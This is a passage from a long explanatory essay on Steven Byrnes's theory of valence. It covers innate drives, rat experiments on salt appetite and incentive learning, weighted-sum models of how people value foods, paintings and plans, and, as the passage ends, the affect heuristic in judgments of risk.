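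The evidence on awareness mostly favours the view that conditioning works through beliefs. Conditioning works better in people who know which things were paired, and the evidence that it works at all in other people is disputed. The false warnings in BeanFest also support this view, since a few sentences were enough to make people avoid beans they had never tried. But an associative theorist can say that reading "these beans are bad" also links the beans with badness in the reader's mind. The theorist can also accept that people sometimes infer what to like, and claim only that this isn't always how they come to like things. That position is compatible with Jones and colleagues' list of several ways an attitude can form.

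A better test is to keep the pairing the same and change what it means. Headache pills nearly always appear with headaches. If that pairing were all that mattered, people who take the pills should come to dislike them, but people who believe the pills end headaches have reason to like them. This counts against the simplest associative account but not against the temporal-difference rule, which depends on what follows the pill, in this case relief.

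However, beliefs don't always control dislikes. Someone who catches a stomach virus the night after eating oysters may find oysters disgusting for months, even though they know the oysters didn't make them ill. Nausea may be a special case, because animals benefit from learning quickly which foods make them ill.

Byrnes's account falls between the two. The rule itself doesn't involve beliefs, so it could work on people who don't notice the pairings. But beliefs partly determine which thought follows which. A person who learns that a bean is poisonous will tend to think of poison after thinking of the bean, and the rule will then lower the bean's valence. The account can therefore explain learning from pairings and from being told, with or without awareness, so none of these experiments can easily count against it.

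It does make one prediction that a purely propositional account doesn't. Suppose researchers told people once, convincingly, that a certain bean causes stomach cramps, then had half of them think of the bean and then the cramps twenty times while the rest did something else. Both groups would believe the same thing about the bean. If liking simply follows belief, they should dislike it equally, but if valence also spreads from thought to thought, the group that kept thinking about the cramps should dislike it more. The researchers would have to check that the repetition hadn't also made that group more certain, since people tend to find repeated claims more credible.

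## Innate drives as the source of valence

Thinking of stomach cramps could make a bean less attractive only if cramps already seemed bad. Learning moves good and bad feelings from one thought to another, so it needs some to start with. Byrnes thinks all these feelings come, directly or indirectly, from innate drives.

### Drives and goals

Some innate drives, such as pain and hunger, concern the body. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes also lists social drives, including one to feel liked or admired and others connected with compassion, revenge and guilt. He thinks there are probably hundreds more. He places the genetically specified circuits for these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though he says other areas contribute.

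Unlike a goal, a drive doesn't depend on learned concepts. Nobody can have the goal "get out of debt" before learning what debt is. Byrnes says that even "a drive to avoid pain" is shorthand for a circuit that detects signals from the body and responds with negative valence, among other things. The circuit isn't trying to avoid anything, but a person who has it will learn what hurts, and avoiding pain will become one of their goals.

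### When a drive overrides the guess

Byrnes uses "valence guess" to mean the brain's learned estimate of a thought's valence. The guess usually becomes the thought's actual valence, but a drive can override it.

Suppose a hungry guest expects to dislike a lentil stew but eats some out of politeness and finds it delicious. A drive marks eating it as good, which overrides the brain's low guess and gives positive valence to whatever the guest is thinking about at that moment, presumably the stew. The brain then raises its guess, so the next time someone offers the stew, the idea is attractive before the guest tastes it. Byrnes also uses overrides to explain why someone can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat while disliking the enemy.

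The circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem are too simple to process the meaning of a dinner invitation. Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that they receive information about the future only as predictions from other parts of the brain, such as a prediction that the person is about to taste salt or feel sick. A thought can therefore trigger a drive before anything happens to the body.

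### The argument that all valence starts with drives

Byrnes states his conclusion briefly, but his account implies an argument for it:

1. A thought has its actual valence either because a drive is overriding the guess or because the guess has passed through.
2. The brain learns its guesses from the actual valences of earlier thoughts.
3. If a guess has passed through, the thought's valence therefore depends on earlier actual valences, each of which came from a drive or from a still earlier guess.
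4. A life has a beginning, so this series can't go back for ever, and the earliest valences must have come from drives.

Byrnes calls the division in step 1 an oversimplification, and it has exceptions, at least artificial ones. The rats kept returning to a painful rod because experimenters were stimulating their neurons with light, which is neither a drive nor an ordinary learned guess.

Step 4 assumes that guesses start out neutral. A newborn's wiring might instead happen to make some thoughts slightly attractive, and learning could then spread this accidental valence to others. The temporal-difference rule partly answers this objection, because valence that no drive renews will fade if γ is below 1. Suppose two thoughts start at +1 and lead only to each other, with r = 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After eleven round trips between them, both are below 0.5, and they keep falling towards 0. With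 γ = 1, both would stay at +1. The argument is therefore stronger if the brain discounts future valence at least slightly.

The conclusion is also partly true by definition. If evolution had given people a dislike of snakes, Byrnes would count whatever produced the dislike as an innate drive. But he makes further claims about what the circuits behind innate drives are like and where most of them are. It would be strong evidence against his account if neuroscientists found that genes built a liking for something as abstract as fairness directly into the cortex, without involving the hypothalamus or brainstem.

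### Curiosity and instruction

People do many things that don't seem to serve any bodily or social need. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) gives the example of a commuter who completes a crossword on the way to work. Finishing it doesn't get her food, and she may never tell anyone about it.

Byrnes could reply that curiosity is an innate drive. Such a drive is at least feasible, since AI researchers have built programs that get extra reward for exploring, or for actions that give them more control over their surroundings. Juechems and Summerfield report that these programs often learn faster, although the extra reward usually supplements an external one.

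It is less clear how a brainstem circuit could reward someone for solving a crossword clue, since the circuit can't interpret the clue. It might not need to if the cortex sent it a general signal whenever something confusing began to make sense. This is plausible, but someone would have to find the signal, because if Byrnes could add a new drive every time people turned out to like something, the claim that all valence comes from drives would explain very little.

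Liking or disliking something because of what other people say is easier to explain, since their words can connect it to something we already like or dislike. Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because an odd number would be bad. This gives them no reason to care. If he says instead that some principle will bring justice to the oppressed, they may become interested, because justice for the oppressed already appeals to them. The false warnings in BeanFest fit this pattern because they connected the beans with losing energy, which the students already wanted to avoid.

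People pick up arbitrary preferences from each other. A ten-year-old whose admired older cousin cares about belt loops might well start counting them. Byrnes could explain this by the drive to feel liked. If so, the child should be less likely to copy the preference from someone whose opinion doesn't matter to them. But a child who assumed that the cousin knew about trousers would behave the same way. An experiment would have to separate admiring someone from thinking them well informed.

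### Can a goal produce its own reward?

Juechems and Summerfield suggest a different source of reward. They begin with what they call "the reward paradox". A program learning a video game receives its score directly, but an animal gets no score from its environment. When it eats an apple, its brain has to work out that the taste is good. Reward must therefore come from inside the animal. Byrnes would agree, and say that innate drives produce it. Juechems and Summerfield accept that the brain has dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. They doubt that these explain everything, because a hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian.

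They build on an idea from the 1940s, Clark Hull's theory that animals act to correct imbalances in the body. In the modern version, an animal has a desired state, or "setpoint", for each need, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the animal closer:

reward = (distance from the setpoints before the action) − (distance after it)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. If we measure straight-line distance, as on a map, the animal is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units from its setpoints, and its reward is the amount by which this distance shrinks. One unit of water would bring the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food would bring it to √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The animal should therefore drink. As it drinks, water becomes less rewarding compared with food, so the animal's preferences can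 change even if the water and food stay the same.

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and physical health. A person who is paying off a loan would then find each payment rewarding because it brings them closer to owing nothing. This would help explain why people work so hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing seems to be the only reward.

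Under this proposal, a goal made of learned concepts can produce reward, whereas in Byrnes's account only innate drives can. But people don't adopt goals at random. If they adopt the goal of owing nothing because they associate debt with hunger or shame, that goal comes partly from innate drives, even if it later produces reward by itself. Byrnes's conclusion would then hold in a weaker form, though even that would be false if people adopted some goals for reasons unrelated to any drive.

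The two accounts differ more clearly about goals that have outlived their purpose. Suppose someone started learning Latin to impress a teacher who has since moved away. If finishing a chapter is rewarding just because it brings them closer to their goal, it should stay rewarding as long as they have the goal. On Byrnes's account, the learned guess may keep them going for a while, but Latin should lose its appeal unless some other drive supports it. But curiosity or the hope of impressing someone else could easily provide that support, so a student who happily carried on with Latin wouldn't refute this account.

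### Same drives, different values

A feeling can originate in an innate drive and still depend mostly on what happened later, so Byrnes's argument doesn't imply that innate drives fix what people value.

The hot stove effect can lead two diners with identical drives to feel differently about the same good restaurant, just because one of them had a bad first meal and never went back.

Other people's opinions add to these differences. A drive to feel admired might make one person want to sing solos if they grew up among choristers, and another want to lift heavier weights if their friends all go to the gym. Byrnes thinks the strength of drives also varies a good deal, so some people want admiration much more than others. He therefore expects people's values to differ with both their innate drives and their life histories, which is one reason he doubts that reflection would lead everyone to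 the same morality.

A person's history can also affect which thoughts a drive responds to. Since drives depend on predictions from the rest of the brain, a drive that responds to the taste of salt can make someone want crisps only if they have learned that crisps are salty.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

If drives can override learned guesses, an animal should sometimes want something that experience has taught it to avoid. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) tested this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Each rat had a tube that delivered liquid straight into its mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat got a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before a sugar solution, and nothing followed a third lever.

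After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

One night, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the signals of a severe salt shortage. The rats had supposedly never been short of salt before. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. None of them had yet tasted salt in this state, so they couldn't have learned that it would now be pleasant.

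The rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever, so they weren't just more excited about everything. More than 80% of them also responded to the salt lever with the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they enjoy a taste. When they finally tasted the salty solution, they seemed to enjoy it, but this didn't make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when the rats had plenty of salt in their bodies again, the lever lost most of its attraction, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

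Neither the lever nor the salt shortage alone explains the change. Robinson and Berridge also checked the brains of other rats for a protein that neurons produce after being active. In the front part of the nucleus accumbens shell, the lever and the shortage together raised this protein's level by 1,700% compared with rats in a normal state. The shortage alone had smaller effects in fewer regions.

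A stored value can't explain why the rats approached the lever. Under the temporal-difference rule, the lever's value was negative after training and could rise only when something better than expected followed it, which hadn't happened yet when the rats approached. On Byrnes's account, the rats still guessed that the lever was bad, but a drive overrode that guess. He points out that it makes sense that rats wouldn't have to learn this response by trial and error, because a lack of salt can kill them.

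### Rats that had to find out

Other rats needed experience to make an adjustment that looks no harder. Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson taught hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without delivering either reward. Sugar water is better than dry pellets for a thirsty rat, but only rats that had previously had both while thirsty worked harder at the action that had earned sugar water. Researchers use the term incentive learning for learning how good something is in a bodily state by consuming it in that state.

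Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same thing when rats became less thirsty. They first let rats try a flavoured drink, either on days when the rats were thirsty or on days when they had plenty of water. Next they taught all the rats to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the final test, half of the rats could drink as much water as they liked. The lever brought nothing during the test, and the researchers compared the number of presses with the number in the last training session:

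| State when they first tried the drink | State during the test | Presses compared with last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that weren't thirsty pressed less only if they had tried the drink in that state before, even though all of them should have had less reason to press. Each group had just eight rats, so the exact percentages mean little. The non-thirsty rats that had tried the drink in that state (40%) pressed reliably less than the other three groups, and those that hadn't (107%) didn't differ reliably from the thirsty rats.

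Once pressing the lever delivered the drink again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their own training rates, than the thirsty rats did. This was true whichever state they had first tried the drink in. The drink was worth less to the rats that weren't thirsty, but those without the earlier experience had to taste it again before this affected how much they pressed.

Rats in these experiments might have learned to associate the whole cage, rather than the lever, with a good or bad drink. To test this, Lopez and colleagues taught 36 more rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had brought the drink they had already tried when not thirsty, so they knew which action led to which drink.

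The two results are hard to explain together. If rats act on stored values, the salt-hungry rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted salt in their new state. If rats can combine what they expect with what their bodies need, Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats should have preferred the sugar water straight away.

### Explaining the difference

Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the salt lever's role as a cue, since the rats didn't have to press it to get anything. They think a distinctive cue can become attractive as soon as the animal's state changes. Choosing an action depends more on memories of how good its outcome was.

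They describe the change in the cue with an equation, which in simplified form is:

attraction of the cue = r + log κ + γ × (value of what comes next)

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ (kappa) represents its current state. When the animal is in the state where it learned about the cue, κ = 1, so log κ = 0 and the cue's value doesn't change. Suppose r = −2 for the salt lever and nothing further follows the lever. If the salt shortage raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, and the lever's attraction becomes about +1.

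The equation reproduces the sudden change, but a single κ for the whole animal would have made the other levers more attractive too. The third lever's value would have risen from 0 to 3. So κ must depend on what each lever predicts, but the equation doesn't explain how. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever brought back a memory of the salty taste itself, separate from how unpleasant it had been, and that the brain worked out a new value for that taste. Juechems and Summerfield make the related complaint that Berridge's theory doesn't say exactly how the brain represents the body's state.

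Byrnes thinks the important difference may be time. In his 2024 post, he proposes that the brain makes many specific predictions, such as that salt or nausea is coming, as well as a general guess about valence. Innate circuits can compare the specific predictions with the body's needs, but these predictions are strong only when the event is seconds away. The valence guess can cover events much further in the future, but it is based only on past experience.

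In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for 8 seconds and the salt arrived as the lever retracted, so a drive could respond to the prediction of salt. In the incentive-learning experiments, a rat had to press a lever, walk to where the food or drink arrived and push open a flap. At the lever, the rat relied on its valence guess, which was out of date unless the rat had tried the food or drink in its new state. Its brain contained the facts that sugar water was coming and that sugar water is good for a thirsty rat, but in separate systems that hadn't combined them.

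The flap provides the best evidence for this explanation. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom went through the flap to the food. Opening a flap is an action, so this result is hard to explain if cues adjust immediately and actions don't. The rats might have smelled the food, but according to Byrnes, a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning mattered less for actions with almost immediate results.

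Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and the idea of watermelon still appealed to him, so he set off to find some. He felt no nausea until he saw the watermelons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

Byrnes discusses a 1983 experiment that at first seems to contradict him. Dickinson and a colleague found that rats suddenly made salt-hungry pressed a lever more, even though salt water had been a short walk away. Some of these rats had learned that the lever opened a door to salt water. Others had learned that it opened a door to plain water and that the salt-water door opened by itself. Both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes concludes that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and that they pressed the lever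 because it was an obvious thing to do. Robinson and Berridge could give a similar explanation, with the cage as the cue.

Byrnes also considers a simpler explanation, that the rats in the salt experiment had learned earlier in life that salt is good when they are short of it. They may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and their ordinary feed was probably a little salty, so they could have learned this from eating it. Earlier learning may also explain why thirsty rats in another experiment immediately worked for very dilute sugar water, which perhaps tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes doubts that earlier learning explains the salt result, but thinks the possibility is worth checking.

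He already knew these results when he worked out his explanation, so its agreement with them is only modest evidence for it. He had given an earlier explanation of the salt experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), a post that he now says contains "lots of mistakes and confusions". In January 2026 he added that the later explanation was oversimplified too. After Dickinson gagged, just thinking of watermelon would probably have made his stomach churn, so some specific predictions in people must extend more than a few seconds ahead.

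A better test would repeat the salt experiment with a half-minute pause between the lever and the salt. If Byrnes is right, salt-hungry rats should be much less attracted to the lever, even if they have learned just as well that salt follows it. The rats would need longer training, because animals learn more slowly when the outcome comes some time after the cue.

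## How the feelings about parts add up to a feeling about a plan

The rats in these experiments had tasted something like salt or sugar water before, so their brains had some record of what to expect. People often judge plans they have never tried, such as moving to a new town or taking up rowing with a colleague. If such a plan appeals to them at once, their brains must have built that first reaction from familiar parts of the plan, because they have no memory of the whole.

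### A weighted sum

Byrnes suggests in *Valence & Normativity* that a thought consists of many small interlocking pieces, and that its valence is roughly a weighted average of theirs. His example is the thought of a teddy bear on one's bed. The pieces include that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. Their weights depend on how the person is thinking, for example on which aspects they attend to and what the bear reminds them of. As a formula:

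V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

V is the valence of the whole thought, vᵢ is the learned valence of one piece, and wᵢ is that piece's weight. Σ means that the brain multiplies each valence by its weight and adds up the results. In an average, the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a friend invites someone who has never swum in a cold lake to try it. Time with the friend has a valence of +5 and cold has a valence of −4. If the friend gets 0.6 of the weight and the cold gets 0.4, the valence of the plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−4) = +1.4, and the person is inclined to say yes. If they then picture the moment of getting in, the weights might change to 0.3 and 0.7. The valence becomes 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1.3, and they look for an excuse. They still like the friend and dislike the cold as much as before. With these numbers, the plan appeals to them as long as the friend has more than 4/9 (about 44%) of the weight.

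The formula also makes the recipe for learned normative heuristics more precise. "The more a plan involves zoos" now means "the more weight the zoo has in the thought of the plan". If a father's liking for zoos is +6, but the zoo has a weight of 0.05 in the thought of a shortcut through its car park, his liking adds only 0.3 to his feeling about the shortcut. The formula assumes that feelings about friends, cold water and zoos are all on one scale, but critics of the common-currency idea dispute this.

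Byrnes describes the model both as additive and as a weighted average, but the two can give different results. Suppose the plan is only to see the friend, valued at +5, and the friend mentions that there will be biscuits, valued at +2. A plain sum raises the plan's value to +7, while an average that gives the biscuits a fifth of the weight lowers it to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = +4.4. Experimenters could tell the two apart by adding mildly pleasant extras to very attractive plans.

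The weights also make the model hard to refute, because choosing them freely can give the swim any valence between −4 and +5. The formula therefore predicts very little about a single choice unless someone measures attention separately. Some evidence suggests that attention matters in the way Byrnes says. Hare, Malmaud and Rangel reported in 2011 that people made better dietary choices when their attention was directed to the healthiness of foods. Enax and colleagues found that people would pay more for healthy foods when the label showed the nutritional information in green and red rather than in plain text. Both labels gave the same facts, so the colours may have increased the weight of healthiness. But people may also like green better than red on a label.

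### Foods that nobody has tasted

Foods are convenient for studying how people value new things, because experimenters can make a new one by combining two familiar ones. Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) made up 13 combinations, including tea jelly, beetroot custard and pesto with Nutella. Zhang and Coppin (2018), in *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, point out that people had no stored value for such foods and had to construct one. Nineteen volunteers saw the foods without tasting or smelling them. While in a brain scanner, they chose between pairs, knowing they would have to eat one of their choices afterwards.

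The researchers then looked for signs that people were recalling the ingredients. When the same neurons respond twice in quick succession, the second response is usually weaker. If people imagine tea jelly by recalling tea and jelly, their response to tea jelly should be weaker just after imagining tea than just after imagining avocado. Early in the experiment, the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex showed this pattern. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the response to jelly was also weaker after tea, as though the two memories had become linked.

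The signs of construction faded as people repeatedly imagined the same combinations. They were also weaker in 19 other people who had already tasted each combination once, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the medial prefrontal cortex. So after one taste, or enough imagining, people may no longer have needed to imagine each food by combining its ingredients. If plans work the same way, someone who has spent a week thinking about the swim may have a single learned feeling about it, and its parts may matter less than they did at first.

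The study shows that people bring the parts to mind together, but it doesn't show that they add up their feelings about them. Someone can like pesto and Nutella separately and dislike them together. The link between ingredients was stronger in people who valued the combinations more, even after the researchers controlled for the values of the individual ingredients. This hints that those values aren't enough to explain how much people value a combination.

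People may also think of the parts one after another. Zhang and Coppin describe a model in which memories arrive one at a time, and each changes a running estimate until it is high or low enough for a decision. If ten memories came to the swimmer's mind, six about the friend and four about cold water, their average valence would be (6 × 5 − 4 × 4) ÷ 10 = +1.4, as before. Each part's weight would then be its share of the time, rather than its share of attention at one moment. In Byrnes's terms, the person would have a series of thoughts, each with its own valence. The evidence is preliminary. In one study, activity in the hippocampus was related to how long people took to choose between familiar foods. In another, patients with damage to the hippocampus had trouble with such choices, although they compared numbers as well as healthy people did.

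### Adding up nutrients

*Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex* (Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty, 2017) tested a weighted sum directly. In the study, 23 people bid for 56 foods, from chocolate bars to smoked salmon. For each bid, they had $3 and could offer $0, $1, $2 or $3, under rules that made it best to bid what the food was worth to them. Later, without warning, they were asked to estimate how much fat, salt, carbohydrate, sugar, protein and vitamins each food contained.

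For each person, the researchers looked for the weights that best predicted the bids from these estimates. They predicted the bid for each food using weights calculated from the other 55, to guard against a formula that fits old data but fails on new data. They tried all 64 possible sets of nutrients, and the best set was fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with the real bids, so the weighted sum explained roughly a fifth of the variation in what a typical person would pay. A similar model correctly separated a person's higher-valued foods from their lower-valued ones 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

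These results are well above chance, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Suzuki and colleagues say that people's past experiences with a food probably matter too, and leave open whether the nutrients combine in some non-linear way. People's beliefs about nutrients predicted their bids better than the actual nutrients did, as one would expect if valence attaches to thoughts about food. In principle, people could have reported beliefs that justified their earlier bids. The researchers think this unlikely, because people would have had to adjust six sets of ratings consistently. Calorie estimates would have been the easiest to adjust, but they predicted the bids poorly.

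In the scans, patterns of activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about all four nutrients, while the inner part carried information about overall value but no detectable information about the nutrients. Activity in the two parts became more closely connected while people were judging a food. This is compatible with the inner part combining the nutrient information into an overall value, though the method can't show which way the information flowed.

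A later study by DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, described in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* (Motoki and Suzuki, 2020), showed that fat and carbohydrate together raise a food's value by more than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, if fat and carbohydrate each added $1 to what someone would pay for a food, the two together might add $2.50. This may help explain why people eat so many chips. An average would fit this result even less well than a sum, because an average can never be higher than the value of the best part.

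Labels are closer to Byrnes's subject, because they add a concept to a food without changing what is in it. In one experiment, people found the same cheesy odour more unpleasant when it was labelled "body odor" than when it was labelled "cheddar cheese". The words might have added their own valence, as the formula says, or they might have changed what people took the smell to be. If words only add valence, "cheddar cheese" should also improve the smell of a rose, which seems unlikely.

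Prices are harder for the formula to explain. Motoki and Suzuki describe an experiment in which the value of buying a food was what the person would pay minus the price, so a higher price lowered that value. In another experiment, people found the same wine more pleasant when they believed it was expensive. "Expensive" therefore can't add the same fixed valence to every thought about wine. Byrnes could say that someone buying wine is thinking about losing money, while someone drinking it is thinking about fine wine. That is plausible, but then the formula works only after someone has correctly identified the pieces of each thought.

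### Adding up the features of paintings

*Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) modeled a person's rating of a painting as a weighted sum of the painting's features. Over four days, six people each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3 while in a scanner. A computer measured simple features of each painting, such as its average hue and brightness. Thirteen people with experience of art judged whether it was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotion. The researchers then found a set of feature weights for each of the six people and used it to predict that person's ratings.

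The predictions were better than chance for all six. A deep neural network, a program that can learn complicated non-linear relations, was only about as accurate, although the researchers think it might have improved with more training. The network was originally built to recognise objects, and nobody specified which features it should use. The same group had earlier found that such a network still came to represent many of the features in their weighted sum.

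So a sum can sometimes do as well as a much more flexible method. However, the sum used features that the researchers had already extracted from the image. Whether a painting is dynamic, for example, isn't a simple weighted sum of the colours of its pixels. Once the difficult work of finding the right features is done, even a complicated judgment may reduce to adding.

The weights in these studies also differ from those in Byrnes's formula. The researchers used one set of weights per person for every food or painting, and chose the weights that made the predictions fit. They didn't ask how much someone liked protein in general and then check whether protein contributed that amount. In Byrnes's terms, they estimated the product wᵢvᵢ without measuring attention or the part's valence. Their results support the idea that parts contribute separately to the whole, but don't show that a part contributes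 according to how much the person likes it.

The paintings even give some reason to doubt the further idea. Iigaya and colleagues note that people can like Edvard Munch's "The Scream" very much, though it shows a negative emotion. In their earlier study, the features that best explained how much people liked a painting didn't include whether its emotion was positive or negative.

Plans also have structure that foods and pictures mostly lack. A smoothie just combines its ingredients, but a plan can be to prevent something, to stop doing it or to let somebody else do it. "Our team beats theirs" and "their team beats ours" have the same parts, so a fan who gave each part the same weight in both thoughts would like both results equally. Evidence from foods and paintings is therefore most relevant to plans whose parts are simply combined, such as swimming in cold water with a friend.

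### When the formula gives the wrong sign

Suppose someone with noisy building work next door hears that it is about to end. Let "building work" have a valence of −6 and a weight of 0.7, and "ending" a valence of +1 and a weight of 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 1 = −3.9, which predicts that the person will dislike the news. If the noise had been worse and "building work" had a valence of −9, the result would be −6.0. The formula therefore predicts that the more someone hates the noise, the less they will welcome its end, when in fact they welcome it more.

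No single valence for "ending" can explain why people welcome the end of building work but dislike the end of a holiday. Since "building work" is negative, "ending" must be positive for the combined thought to feel good. But "ending" must be negative for the end of a holiday to feel bad, since "holiday" is positive. Changing how much attention each part gets can't meet both conditions, as long as every weight is positive and the parts keep their valences.

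Byrnes raises this problem himself. His main example, addressed to pro-Israel readers, is the thought "I will fight against Hamas". The thought has to include the concept of Hamas, but the less these readers like Hamas, the more they like the idea of fighting it. He adds that phrases such as "X is false" and "I'm opposed to X" produce more examples. Someone who likes X may also be put off by the news that a group they hate likes it.

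He responds that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" can be its own concept with positive valence, even if "Hamas" by itself is negative. In the same way, "the end of the building work" could be a single concept with a valence of +5. The formula would then give the right sign.

One reader objected that this looks ad hoc, because Byrnes introduced the new concept only after the old ones had failed and gave no reason to expect that a suitable set of concepts would always exist. The objection is strong, because if every troublesome thought can count as a single piece, the formula can fit any set of likes and dislikes by giving each whole thought its own valence. It then makes none of the predictions about new thoughts that were the reason for having a formula.

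It also seems unlikely that people have a ready-made piece for every case. If a council scrapped its fee for window boxes, a resident with six of them would be pleased straight away, even if they had never thought about the fee ending. Their pleasure must depend on something they had already learned about fees, or about things ending in general.

Byrnes replied that he hadn't tried to justify the linear model and that the reader was entitled to doubt it. Little else in the series depends on it, apart from a discussion of brainstorming. He thought a weaker claim would be enough there, such as that valence is approximately linear in some circumstances. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, and it would also be enough for most learned normative heuristics. For example, someone who likes zoos will usually be drawn to plans that involve them, though not to plans to close them.

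Another reader proposed that the brain learns a non-linear function. It might learn that "I will fight against X" becomes more attractive as X becomes less attractive, much as people learn how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. Perhaps the brain never calculates a separate valence for X. "Liking zoos" would then be a summary of how a person reacts to many thoughts about zoos, not a quantity the brain uses to produce those reactions. This view easily explains the window boxes, because the resident has learned what scrapping does in other cases. But it is compatible with almost any pattern of likes and dislikes unless someone specifies which functions the brain learns easily.

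### Byrnes's revised answer

In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote his explanation to say that only the valence guess, the brain's learned estimate, is roughly linear. When an innate drive overrides the guess, the formula may not hold. For example, the parts of a thought about an enemy's defeat may add up to something unpleasant, but a social drive marks the whole thought as good.

Byrnes explains thoughts about the absence of something bad differently. Someone who thinks "I'm gonna avoid traffic" is probably imagining clear roads rather than traffic jams, so the thought is made up mostly of good parts. In other cases, the person may alternate between imagining the bad thing, which makes them anxious, and realising that it won't happen, which brings relief. He suspects innate drives contribute to the relief.

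He presents all this tentatively. He says he hasn't worked out every detail and that some of the answer is probably dangerous to publish. He feels strongly that the guess is linear, for reasons involving the brain's anatomy and learning algorithms, but he doesn't give them in the post, so readers have to judge the proposal mainly by how well it fits the examples.

The explanation of traffic is the stronger part of the revision. Byrnes's formula has always applied to thoughts rather than sentences, and the words "avoid traffic" needn't match what someone is picturing. The same explanation could cover the window boxes, if the resident immediately pictures flowers and a little more money. The appeal to drives is weaker, because Byrnes could explain any case in which the sum gives the wrong sign by citing some drive.

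The revision also implies, strangely, that people who enjoy imagining their enemy's defeat every evening should slowly come to dislike the enemy less, because the brain learns from each override. Suppose that "my enemy" has a valence of −6 and "defeat" has a valence of 0, each with a weight of 0.5, so the guess for the enemy's defeat is −3. A drive sets the actual valence to +4, which makes the prediction error +7. The usual way to train a weighted sum is to correct each piece in proportion to its weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, each piece rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 7 = 0.35, so "my enemy" goes from −6 to −5.65. Repeating this would gradually weaken the dislike unless other thoughts, such as memories of what the enemy did, kept it going.

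Byrnes could avoid this result if "my enemy's defeat" became a separate piece that received most of the correction. The tea jelly experiment makes this more plausible, because a combination that people have imagined often enough may get its own representation. That would be a principled explanation of where some of the new concepts come from, but it would apply only to familiar combinations. The first time someone had such a thought, they would still need a drive or a more pleasant picture to make it attractive.

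The revised view differs from the idea of a learned non-linear function in some cases, such as when someone has almost none of the drive that makes an enemy's defeat enjoyable. Under the revised view, the weighted sum should then determine how that person feels about an unfamiliar thought of defeating an enemy, so the more they hate the enemy, the more the thought should repel them. A learned function could make the thought appealing even without the drive. To test this, researchers would need to measure the drive without asking how much the person enjoys such thoughts.

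Traffic would be easier to study. Researchers could ask people in a scanner to imagine a route that avoids traffic, then show them a clear road or a jam. If Byrnes is right, people who like the route should mostly picture clear roads, so their brains should respond less strongly than usual when they see one. If they pictured jams and still liked the route, with no sign of anxiety or relief, that would be evidence against his explanation.

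## How liking and disliking affect beliefs and categories

A driver who likes a certain route may also believe that it is faster than it is. People often answer questions of fact partly by how they feel, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone judging how dangerous pesticides are could try to remember what they know about poisonings, but it is quicker to notice that they dislike pesticides and conclude that the danger must be high. Slovic and colleagues use "affect heuristic" to mean relying on such quick reactions to danger.

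### Judging risks and benefits under time pressure

Surveys had found that people tend to see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics as the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, expected actual risks and benefits to rise together. A very useful activity may be safe or dangerous, but society would probably ban a dangerous one that did little good. They suggested that people base both judgments on a single feeling, so someone who likes vaccines rates their benefits high and their risks low.

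They first tested this by hurrying people. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits to society of 23 things, including cars, pesticides, surfing and eating beef. For 28 of them, a clock ran down in 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. If hurried people rely more on feelings, their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed.

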